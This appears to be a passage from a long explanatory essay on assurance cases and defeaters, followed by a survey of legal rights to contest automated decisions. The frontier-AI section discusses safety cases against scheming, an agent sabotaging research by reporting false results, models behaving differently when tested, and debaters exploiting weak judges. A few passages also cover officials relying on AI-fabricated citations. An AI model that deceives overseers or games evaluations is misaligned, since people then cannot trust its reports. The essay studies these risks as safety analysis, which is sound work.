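| Second subclaim | Goal | Neither the procedure nor the city's roads will change in a way that raises the rate |
| Its evidence | Solution | The log of changes to the fraud rule, and the city's list of roadworks |
| Assumption | Assumption (oval) | The restaurants' logs, which the investigators used, are accurate |

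With no failures in 400 random cases, the platform can be 95% confident that last year's rate was below about 0.75%.

### Three challenges to the case

GSN's *dialectic extension* lets a reviewer attach a challenge to any element or link in the diagram and put a large cross through any that are defeated. Suppose a reviewer attaches three defeaters to the platform's case.

| Defeater | What it attacks | Response |
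|---|---|---|
| The investigators had seen the original verdicts and may simply have agreed with them | The audit | The platform repeats the audit with the verdicts hidden, on 800 suspensions, and finds two wrongful |
| A new underpass will open, and last year's audit can't cover it | The second subclaim | The city's schedule shows that it opens after the six months end |
| Someone could transmit false satellite signals to honest couriers' phones, and the investigators wouldn't notice | The first subclaim | The platform can't rule this out, but estimates that it affects at most one suspension in 1,000 |

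*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) allows an author to refute a defeater, change the case or the system so that it no longer applies, or accept it as a *residual risk* if it is small enough. The platform refuted the point about the underpass, changed its evidence in response to the point about the verdicts, and accepted the risk from the transmitter.

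The first defeater was serious. Two wrongful suspensions in 800 are compatible with a rate of up to about 0.8%, so the claim survives. But if the platform had repeated the audit on only 400 suspensions and found one wrongful, the upper limit would have been about 1.2%, and the audit would no longer have supported the claim. Adding 0.1 percentage points for the transmitter brings the total to about 0.9%. The 0.1 is the weakest number in the case because nobody has measured it.

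Bloomfield and colleagues suggest keeping refuted defeaters in the file as a commentary for later readers. For example, if the platform extends its claim from six months to a year, the objection about the new underpass has to be reconsidered.

### Confidence as the removal of doubt

*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein) proposes basing confidence in an assurance case on removing doubts. The principle goes back to Francis Bacon, who argued in 1620 that one establishes a theory by refuting the reasons it might be false. In an *eliminative argument*, the author lists every source of doubt about the claim, the evidence and the inferences, then shows why particular doubts no longer hold. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as "absence of doubt".

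On this view, evidence is valuable only if it removes a doubt. Another 10,000 traces from open streets would add to the platform's file but would not address a doubt about underpasses.

Bloomfield and colleagues use the example of an electrician who has installed a light. She lists what could be wrong with it (the bulb, the switch or the wiring) and rules out each. Her conclusion that the light works follows only if her list is complete. Someone might object that the light works now but may soon fail, and checking the three items more carefully would not answer this objection.

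Goodenough and colleagues also proposed a way to express the resulting confidence. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes it as a *Baconian probability*, written *x*|*y*, where *y* is the number of defeaters in the argument and *x* is the number resolved. The platform's case would score 2|3 while the defeater about the transmitter is unresolved, and 3|3 if accepting the risk counts as resolving it.

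This score ignores how much each doubt matters. The platform would also score 2|3 if it had resolved the doubts about the transmitter and the underpass but not the one about the biased audit, although it would then have no trustworthy evidence. An author can improve the score by splitting one trivial doubt into ten and resolving them all, which turns 2|3 into 11|12. A careful team that finds 20 defeaters and resolves 17 will also look worse than a careless one that finds three and resolves them all.

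Supporters can reply that *x*|*y* is not meant as a fraction. A score of 17|20 means only that 17 of 20 known doubts have been eliminated, and confidence rises with each one by an amount the method doesn't define. That is a fair defence of the notation, but it means accepting the objection. The score can track progress on one list of doubts, but a regulator can't use it to judge which of two cases is stronger, or whether either is strong enough.

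### Attempts to weigh the doubts

Several researchers have tried to give defeaters weights. In *Certus* (2025), a language for assessing confidence in assurance cases, belief in a defeater is a matter of degree, so a far-fetched defeater lowers confidence in a claim less than a probable one.

Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 paper describes a simpler method, the *sum of doubts*. If the platform is 95% confident in the first subclaim and 97% confident in the second, its doubts are 5% and 3%, so it can be at least 92% confident that both hold. But if someone deletes the second subclaim, the calculated confidence rises to 95%, although the case has lost an argument it needs. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this but answer that the remaining subclaim would no longer imply the top claim, so someone would have to repair and reassess the argument. In August 2025, they added a note saying they no longer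 recommend the method for general use because they have since developed more precise methods.

They also cite a study by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of 12 proposals for calculating confidence in assurance cases. Graydon and Holloway altered the proposals' own examples and got implausible results from all 12. A single confidence percentage for a whole case therefore deserves little trust at present.

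The courier platform can take a more modest approach because its claim is about a number. For each open defeater, it can work out how much the estimated rate would change if the defeater were true. The platform estimates that the transmitter would change the rate by 0.1 points, whereas a biased audit would invalidate the estimate altogether. It therefore makes sense to investigate the audit first.

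### When no credible doubt would change the decision

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby's manifesto for a stricter kind of assurance case, requires a case to be *indefeasible*. This means that its authors and assessors have considered the credible doubts thoroughly enough to be confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. Small doubts may remain if people have identified them and judged them harmless. This standard does not depend on counting or weighing, and it also gives people a point at which they may stop working on the case.

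Assurance 2.0 requires each step of the argument to be deductive so that gaps are easier to see. If the subclaims only "strongly suggest" the claim above them, either the step is a fallacy or a subclaim is missing. Each step also needs a *side-claim* that states why the subclaims are sufficient. For the platform, the side-claim would be that if conditions do not get worse, the rate in the coming months will be no higher than the rate measured last year. The electrician's side-claim would be that only three parts of a light matter, which is what the objection about future failure disputes.

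The author also presents evidence in two steps, first stating what somebody measured and then what follows from it. The platform's investigators classed two of 800 suspensions as wrongful, but the platform needs to know that fewer than 1% *were* wrongful. Writing these as separate claims exposes a fourth defeater, which is that the investigators might miss some wrongful suspensions. If they recognise only 60%, the limit of 0.8% becomes about 1.3% and the top claim fails, even though the platform had dealt with all three of the reviewer's objections.

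Bloomfield and Rushby recommend checking how well the evidence discriminates, for example by its likelihood ratio. An investigator who approves nearly every suspension will report very few wrongful ones whatever the true rate, so the likelihood ratio of his report is close to 1. The platform could test its investigators by mixing in cases where it knows the courier was honest, such as test rides by its own staff. To keep the total below 1%, the investigators would have to recognise about nine in ten such cases.

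Until the platform has done this, Assurance 2.0 classes the affected claim as *unsupported*, along with every claim that depends on it, up to the top claim. An objection has this effect even if it is uninvestigated and consists only of "I think there is something wrong here". GSN instead leaves experts to judge how far the effect extends.

The strict rule protects against authors ignoring awkward questions, but it could also let an opponent block any case by raising vague doubts indefinitely. Assurance 2.0's remedy is to investigate each doubt and either dismiss it or refine it into a specific defeater. Someone must still decide which doubts are credible enough to keep, so indefeasibility remains a human judgement. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that this judgement may rest on an analysis of hazards "which can never be declared perfect".

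### A card for each defeater

Decisions about which doubts to dismiss are easier to check if someone writes down the reasons. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a standard form for this. A card records what the defeater attacks, why it matters, who raised it and with what expertise, when it arises, where in the system it applies, and how the developers have responded. It also records the defeater's status (open, mitigated or accepted) and the remaining risk.

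One of their examples is a small drone that must detect other aircraft while flying out of its operator's sight. The developers had assumed that combining several sensors makes detection more reliable. According to the card, poorly calibrated sensors can instead reinforce one another's errors, and the problem appeared in 15% of 100 test missions. The response is to stop the camera from pointing too close to the sun. The card also lists radar clutter as a cause, so this response covers only part of the problem. The defeater remains open on the card, with a warning that several sensors may still degrade at once.

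Gohar and colleagues derived 16 requirements for such records from 46 papers and their own experience. They then filled in cards for the drone and for a molecular device that computes with DNA, and published 12 more cards covering seven systems. These examples show that people who know the form well can use it in quite different fields. Nobody else has tried the cards in a study, and the team leaves user studies to future work, so it is still unknown whether cards help reviewers find more errors.

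They also warn of *defeater hacking*, in which an author lists and resolves many minor doubts but omits the serious ones. A card makes this a little harder because readers can see each entry's severity and the reasons for dismissing it. But a dishonest author can still choose not to write a card.

### Language models as reviewers

Reviewing a case takes a lot of work. Yu and colleagues mention that a safety case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Reviewers often have to piece together the argument from such material before they can criticise it, and may end up checking the presentation instead of the reasoning.

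Yu and colleagues therefore turned established review criteria into formal rules, wrote prompts from them, and had four language models review several assurance cases from healthcare, cars and computing. They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness. DeepSeek-R1 did best and GPT-4.1 came second, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash behind them. The models detected some real problems, but they also reported some that didn't exist and made comments too general to help an author. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have to refine the reviews.

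Current models are much stronger, so that conclusion may be out of date. The scores are a more lasting limitation, because a review can be coherent and informative and still miss the flaw that matters. A better test would plant known flaws in sound cases and count how many each reviewer found and how many false alarms it raised. A model that reviews a case it helped to write may also miss the same flaws as the author.

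### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers and governments have begun to consider safety cases for *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models. Their claims can be very demanding. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examines a case about criminals misusing a model for cyber attacks. One claim in the case is that monitoring detects *all* novel attacks within a day, and the evidence for this claim already has a defeater attached. If the developer can neither remove nor reduce a significant doubt of this kind, the whole case fails.

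Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and colleagues went further in *An Alignment Safety Case Sketch Based on Debate* (2025). They consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. Their argument that the agent won't do this has four main claims.

1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
2. An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest.
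3. The agent will not become much less honest while in use.
4. The company can tolerate some errors.

The theory of debate bears on the second claim. Obfuscated arguments are a defeater for that claim because a dishonest agent could win with them. Prover-estimator debate offers an answer only if its stability assumptions hold for the questions the agent works on, and the defeater remains open until somebody shows that they do. Evidence that trained debaters learn to exploit a weak judge also counts against the claim. Buhl and colleagues present their work as a sketch and identify the problems that further research would have to solve to make it convincing.

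*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) gives a more detailed example. A fictional company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people, wants to use a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. It starts from a real safety case that Google DeepMind published for that model, which argued that the model lacked the abilities needed to cause severe harm by *scheming*, or secretly pursuing aims of its own. The paper collects 18 defeaters to RobotCorp's version of the case, six of which are in the table.

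| Defeater | Status | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| There was no evidence that oversight designed for human staff works equally well for AI | Superseded by a new argument | Low |
| AI may act faster than its overseers can respond | Unresolved | High |
| A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently | Open | High for the inherited argument |
| Tools and memory may give the agent abilities that the tested model lacked | Open | High |
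| Human results were noisy, and the comparison with the model reverses on two of five tasks | Open | Moderate |
| Nobody derived the numerical target of 1 in 10,000 or assessed confidence in it | Open | Moderate |

Of the 18 defeaters, one was superseded and the other 17 were open or unresolved, six of them rated high. In Baconian terms, the case scores 1|18 at best. Barrett and colleagues planned to remove the inherited argument about the model's inabilities, which accounts for 11 of the 18. Removing it would raise the score to 1|7 without resolving any defeaters. They regard open defeaters as showing where a developer needs more evidence or argument, not as a sign that the case will fail. That is reasonable for a draft, though it wouldn't justify using the agent.

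The exercise also shows why one organisation can't reuse another's case unchanged. Google DeepMind's claim covered use inside Google, under Google's oversight, but RobotCorp would buy the model without that oversight. The two companies also differ on what harm is unacceptable. Reviewers took "severe harm" in the original case to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million.

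Because of these problems, the team changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for more safeguards and evidence. Working on the safety case had thus led the team away from the conclusion it started with. But this was a 12-week role-playing exercise by a small team with no product to sell, and one member had helped create Assurance 2.0.

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs continue. Such a case has to cover a model that doesn't exist yet, so its evidence has to come from earlier versions or from theory. The natural place to attack is the inference from the tested version to the next one. The courier platform's case has a similar weakness, since it depends on the coming months resembling the last year. An ability that appears halfway through training could undermine the developer's case, as a new underpass could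 undermine the platform's. A developer can reduce the problem by claiming less, for example that the run is safe until the next round of tests.

### Arguing for a conclusion already chosen

People who write an assurance case usually want it to succeed. The best-known criticism of the method followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for 30 years. Writing the case had become a paperwork exercise, and they missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft.

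Eliminative argumentation is partly a response to this weakness. In *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation*, the software company BlackBerry QNX describes asking its engineers to argue that their system is *unsafe*. People tend to notice evidence for whatever they are trying to show, so the company gets the engineers to look for faults. The idea is sensible, but this is the company's own account of it. An engineer who knows the product ships next month may also prefer doubts she can resolve by then. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) treats the possibility that personal bias has affected a case as a defeater, which at least obliges the case's author to respond to it.

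Barrett and colleagues also suggest testing whether the person who approves the case understands it. She would have to explain the argument in her own words, predict what would happen if a piece of evidence turned out to be weak, and list what she does not understand and whether the decision depends on it. These tests would be especially useful if a language model had written a fluent case that nobody fully understood. The team has designed the tests but has not yet tried them.

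A second criticism is that reviewers lack independence. Normally the developer reviews its own case first, and a certifying authority then accepts or rejects it. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to commission their own analyses, which can produce evidence the developer never looked for. But an outside reviewer can still fail to check the work properly, as Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the outside adviser on the Nimrod project, had done. An assessor needs time, access to the system and no stake in the result. For frontier models, access may be the hardest to secure, since the developer controls the model and most of the evidence.

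Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases" and make them short and easy to understand, so that people would use them to look for dangers. A shorter case is also easier for an outsider to attack, although it may leave out the detail that would reveal a mistake.

Unknown defeaters are the hardest problem, because nobody can refute an objection that nobody has raised. Lists of common weaknesses help a little. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) offers one based on published cases, which can serve as prompts for reviewers. Reviewers can also look at how another field handles a similar danger. When Barrett and colleagues compared RobotCorp's case with official British guidance on staff who betray their employers, they noticed that the case did not address whether an AI agent might influence employees or help an outsider get into the company's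 systems.

An author can also let the people affected look for defeaters. Couriers know about the underpass and the broken satellite reception behind the station, and they have good reason to report them. Their appeals also test the top claim directly. If the platform suspends 2,000 couriers over the six months and 60 of them prove that they were where their phones said they were, at least 3% of the suspensions were wrongful and the claim is false, even if the platform has answered every defeater in its diagram. Appeals work only if suspended couriers can find out what to contest and somebody examines their evidence.

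## Contest and appeal in law and practice

When a platform suspends a courier in the European Union, she has some legal right to learn why and to have a person reconsider. Her main protection is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It bars decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal consequences for a person or affect them to a similar degree, as losing an income does. The ban has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for the platform's contract with her, a law authorises it, or she has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, she can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision.

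A company might try to avoid GDPR Article 22 by splitting the work, so that one firm calculates a score and another acts on it. The EU's Court of Justice limited this tactic in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023, case C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and the bank made the decisions. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, which applies even if nobody objects.

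The right to an explanation comes from Article 15 of the GDPR. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court of Justice ruled that the customer could demand an account of the procedure and principles actually applied to the data. A complicated formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. Such a counterfactual is weak evidence if the company chooses it. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to show the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

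Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of a high-risk system, such as software for recruiting or managing workers. According to National Law Review, the requirements for these systems will not apply until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is outside the chapter that lawmakers postponed, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system are inside that chapter, so a worker probably can't rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

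The UK has relaxed its rules on automated decisions. As the law firm Mills & Reeve explains in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies base such decisions on their legitimate interests, which EU law does not. Companies must still tell people about the decisions and offer a way to contest them, including review by a human.

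| Law | Who can use it | What she can demand | Where she can take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone seriously affected by a solely automated decision | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision | The company, then a data protection authority or a court |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The same person | An account of how the company used her data to reach the result | The same |
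| AI Act, Article 86 | Someone seriously affected by a decision based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person took it | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Whoever used the system, then the authority that supervises it |
| UK Act of 2025 | Someone seriously affected by a decision without meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to respond, and human review | The company, then the UK regulator or a court |

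Couriers will have stronger rights under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and the platform must answer a request for review within two weeks.

### Uber and the missing human

The Dutch authority fined Uber for decisions that software had made alone. According to CNIL, these were temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and temporary or permanent deactivations for low ratings. IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) reports that the authority also found that Uber had breached its duty to inform by not adequately telling drivers that software made these decisions. A driver who doesn't know this has little reason to consider invoking Article 22.

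Uber disputes the facts as well as the size of the fine. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the software suspended drivers for reasons such as taking unnecessary detours or accepting trips they did not mean to complete. Uber says these suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also says that few drivers were affected, and that it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. But that figure covers only one year and one reason for deactivation, and it leaves out everyone suspended for suspected fraud, so it is a poor measure of the total harm.

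Uber told reporters that it had ended the fraud suspensions in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022, years before the fine, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026). The fine equals 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover. None of it goes to the drivers, but a Swiss digital-rights group is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them. Mills & Reeve say that Uber has appealed, so a court may still narrow the findings or reduce the fine.

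### A grant appeal that excluded new evidence

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays 370 rand a month to adults with little or no income. The regulations required people to apply online. Software then compared each application with government databases and the applicant's bank account, and refused anyone who had received more than 624 rand that month.

Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, found most of this procedure unlawful. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable. People were still listed as receiving student aid or unemployment insurance long after they had stopped receiving it. The government said applicants should update their own entries, but the judge called this absurd because the databases belong to the government.

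The inference from deposits to income was also flawed. Daily Maverick's *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of an unemployed woman whose relatives send her money for an aunt's funeral. The software detects the deposit and refuses her the grant. Twala ruled that "income" means money received regularly from work, business or investments, which excludes a collection for a funeral. He also struck down the bank check because it could not identify a deposit's purpose.

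The appeal could not correct this error. Applicants had 90 days to appeal online, but they could not submit evidence they had left out of the original application, and the online form had no place for it. The woman in the example could not have told the tribunal about the funeral, so the tribunal would have had the same information about the deposit as the software and presumably reached the same conclusion. The government conceded in court that the appeal was too narrow.

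The campaigners lost one challenge, in which they wanted the judge to strike out two questions on the form. The questions ask how applicants usually get by and how much money they received last month, including gifts. The campaigners argued that gifts are irrelevant to whether someone qualifies. Twala saw nothing wrong with asking, as long as the agency counts only what the law treats as income. A challenger can therefore stop information from being used without stopping its collection.

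The government's best argument was about scale. The government said that excluding irregular payments from "income" would cost up to 60 billion rand a year, and that without the bank check, people who didn't need the grant would receive it. Twala agreed that a scheme this large needs safeguards against fraud, but rejected safeguards that save money by keeping out people who qualify. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that counsel for the social development department told the appeal hearing that its staff could never do by hand what the online system does for 15 million people a month.

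The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. It had still not ruled by late November, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. An appeal normally suspends an order in South Africa, so most applicants have probably gained nothing so far from the judgment under appeal.

### Judgments that nobody could find

On 11 August 2026, a customs commissioner in Mumbai relied on two Supreme Court judgments in an order against the company Quanta Logistics. The company said that neither judgment appeared in any law report or database, and that the commissioner had used AI without thinking independently. It asked for copies on 1 September but received none. On 30 October, the Bombay High Court quashed the order by consent and sent the case back to the commissioner, who was given eight weeks from 5 November to finish.

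The order's weak point was its legal support, but the court made no finding about how the order was written. Contestability's *A reason anyone can check is easy to contest* (2026) notes that the court recorded the company's account but did not record that it had checked the citations or that the department had admitted using AI. The customs authorities did not defend the order.

The company could find its ground for a challenge because Supreme Court judgments are public. *Contestability* contrasts this with a hypothetical order based on an unexplained risk score, which an importer cannot look up. To challenge the order, she would need the customs office to have kept the inputs, and someone with the authority to rerun the calculation. The courier who receives a message about "suspected location fraud" is in the same position.

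In a similar case, the Indian Supreme Court did check the citations. Customs officials in Surat had imposed a penalty of about 4.25 billion rupees on a diamond trader, Vijay Gadiya, for declaring natural diamonds as laboratory-grown. Datta (2026), in *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya vs Union Of India*, reports that the judges looked up each cited judgment and article. Some did not exist or had fake citations, and others did not support the point the official had cited them for. The court quashed the penalty on 2 September 2026 without deciding whether Gadiya had misdeclared anything. Mint's *Supreme Court sets aside ₹425 crore penalty over fake legal citations* explains that the court applied its July ruling that a decision based on fabricated authorities cannot stand, even if they had only an indirect bearing on it.

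The Gujarat High Court had dismissed Gadiya's first challenge in January 2026, leaving the penalty in place even though anyone with access to a legal database could have discovered the fake citations. An appeal tests a decision only on the points that somebody examines.

Decisions that cite fabricated authorities can also contain ordinary careless errors. Bar and Bench describes an earlier Bombay case in which a tax officer cited three precedents that did not exist and recorded that a supplier had not replied, when it had. The tax department's lawyer admitted that nobody could find the precedents and that the officer appeared to have overlooked the reply.

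### What appeal figures measure

Suppose a platform makes 1,000 decisions against people, who appeal 100 of them and win 80 of those appeals. The platform could correctly say that it reversed only 8% of its decisions, while a critic could correctly say that 80% of the decisions reviewed were wrong. But 900 decisions were never reviewed, so even if every appeal was decided correctly, the total number of wrong decisions could be anywhere from 80 to 980.

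Medicare Advantage plans are private health insurance plans that the US government pays to cover older and disabled people, and they often require approval before treatment. KFF, a health policy organisation, reported in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 50 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2023* (2025) that the plans denied 3.2 million requests that year. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7% of the denials, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly. Appeals fully or partly reversed about 9.6% of all denials, while about 88% of denials were never appealed. A reversal does not always mean that the insurer made a mistake on the evidence it had, since doctors often send in missing records with an appeal.

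A random sample of denials avoids the bias introduced by who chooses to appeal. In 2022, the inspector general of the US health department reported on 250 randomly selected denials that large Medicare Advantage insurers issued during one week in June 2019. About 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Although this is still a lot of wrongly refused treatment, it is far below the success rate of appeals, which suggests that people with strong cases are much more likely to appeal. The comparison is rough because the years differ and appeals can include new evidence.

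The EU's Digital Services Act lets people dispute a platform's moderation decisions before independent bodies, whose rulings do not bind the platform. The European Commission says these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed. Platforms make billions of moderation decisions a year, so these disputes show almost nothing about their overall error rate.

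At the South African hearing, Jason Brickhill, counsel for the campaigners, said that there were a million grant appeals a month and that 99% failed.

| Decisions | Appeals or disputes | Share that succeeded | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage denials, 2023 | 11.7% of denials | 81.7%, at least partly | KFF |
| EU platform moderation, first half of 2025 | More than 1,800 | 52% of closed cases | European Commission |
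| South African relief grants | About a million a month | 1% | Brickhill, in argument |

Brickhill also cited estimates that up to 33% of applicants in South Africa were wrongly excluded, although the last row, read on its own, would suggest that the country's decisions were by far the best. The two figures are compatible because the appeal relied on the same databases as the original decisions and the tribunal could not consider new evidence from applicants. If such an appeal rejects valid and invalid complaints about equally often, its results are not evidence of whether the original decisions were correct. The department's counsel replied that unsuccessful applicants learn the reason and can correct the database entry, but that doesn't help someone whose bank record is accurate yet misleading.

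A platform can estimate its error rate by auditing cases that nobody appealed. In the example of 1,000 decisions, suppose it re-examines a random sample of 400 of the 900 untested decisions and finds that 60, or 15%, were wrong. The estimate for all decisions is then 8% + 0.9 × 15% = 21.5%. The audit has to use evidence beyond the original file, or it will repeat the South African tribunal's mistake.

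### Whether human reviewers correct the machine

A legal right to human review gives little protection if the reviewer approves whatever the software recommends. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used a system to reject more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is too little time to examine a patient's records. Cigna disputed the account and said the system sped up payment for routine tests.

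People who take their time can also follow an AI's suggestions too readily. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%.

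*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, offers more encouraging evidence from an American child-protection hotline. A technical fault had caused the software to miscalculate some families' risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They also had information from the call and from administrative records, which probably helped them notice that some scores didn't fit.

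Courts can disagree, on the same facts, about whether humans had a real role in a decision. In 2020, drivers whom Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud sued in Amsterdam, arguing that software had made the decisions. Uber said that two members of its risk team had to agree on each deactivation, and the district court rejected the drivers' claim in 2021. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely reversed that judgment because Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was more than symbolic.

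The share of decisions that reviewers overturn does not show how well they review, because a reviewer who overturns 5% may be approving cases unread or carefully checking an excellent model. Mixing in cases with known answers is more informative, and the platform could do this with the investigators for its assurance case. Suppose a reviewer upholds 95 of 100 correct suspensions and 80 of 100 wrongful ones. Her approval then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. If the platform was 50% sure that a courier had cheated, it should be about 54% sure after she agrees, so the courier would learn almost nothing from being told that the decision was "confirmed by a human".

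National Law Review describes a genuine reviewer as someone with enough information, authority and ability to depart from the system's recommendation. For the courier, that means someone who can ask the restaurant for its log and lift the suspension without a manager's approval. The reviewer also needs enough time, and the platform should not judge her by how often she agrees with the software. She could record her view of the evidence before seeing the score of 0.91, so that the score is less likely to anchor her judgement. She should still see the score afterwards if the model detects things that people miss.

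Review also works better when the reviewer did not make the original decision. ETV Bharat's *SC Quashes Rs 425 Cr Customs Penalty, Slams AI-Generated Precedents* (2026) quotes the Supreme Court's instruction that a different officer of the same rank must decide Gadiya's case. The Bombay order names only the commissioner's office, so the same person may decide again. A new officer has no earlier mistake to defend, though one from the same department may share the department's interest in collecting the penalty.

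### When a decision becomes final

Disputes have to end at some point because evidence disappears and other people need to rely on the outcome. The South African regulations allowed 90 days for an appeal, while the Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to a platform. A short limit is harsh if the person can't yet know what went wrong. The Uber drivers needed outside help to learn how software had affected them. A fairer rule would start the time limit when the platform gives a reason that the courier can check.

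A procedure also needs some limit on repeated challenges. Suppose a reviewer wrongly clears 5% of cheats, and a cheat can keep appealing, each time to a new reviewer. After ten appeals, he has a 40% chance of having won at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Repeated appeals help honest couriers too, but the platform can allow only one appeal on a given set of evidence and still protect them by reopening the case if new evidence appears. The Digital Services Act instead requires platforms to temporarily stop handling complaints, after a warning, from people who frequently submit obviously unfounded ones.

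Volume is a harder problem. If each of a million monthly appeals took a reviewer ten minutes, the work would take about 167,000 hours a month, or roughly 1,200 full-time staff. Language models can now write a plausible appeal in seconds, so appeals may come from people who would once have given up and from fraudsters with hundreds of accounts. A fee would reduce the number, but it would also deter honest applicants for a grant of 370 rand. Under the Digital Services Act, a platform that loses before an independent body pays the fees, while a user who loses does not have to reimburse the platform unless she clearly acted in bad faith. The rule gives platforms a reason to avoid mistakes.

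Software can decide some appeals if it may only grant them, never refuse them. For example, it could lift a courier's suspension automatically when the restaurant's log confirms that the courier was there, and send every other appeal to a person. To fool the software, a cheat would have to falsify the restaurant's log, which is harder than writing a persuasive letter.

The most effective way to reduce appeals is to correct the rule that causes them. A successful challenge should change the rule when the reason it succeeded also applies to other people. If the courier wins because a photograph shows her at the customer's door, only her case changes, but if she wins because the detector can't interpret traces from the underpass, every suspension based on such a trace is in doubt. Suppose the platform has suspended 60 couriers because of these traces, and 11 of the 12 who appealed have won for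 this reason. The platform should then reopen the 48 unappealed cases itself.

Courts can force such a change, as Twala did when he redefined "income" for every applicant. Robodebt continued for years while individual recipients won their cases, partly because nobody had to apply those results to anyone else. Judges can also use one dispute to examine a wider practice. In February 2026, a company complained to the Gujarat High Court that a tax official had relied on non-existent judgments. The Indian Express article *GST commissioner accused of relying on AI-generated non-existing and unrelated orders* reports that the court proposed rules for how all officials with similar powers should use case law.

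A general correction can create a new weakness. If the platform ignores every jump in position near the underpass, a cheat only has to fake a position there. The platform could instead check the restaurant's log before suspending anyone for a jump at that spot, which would clear honest riders without giving cheats a safe place to operate.
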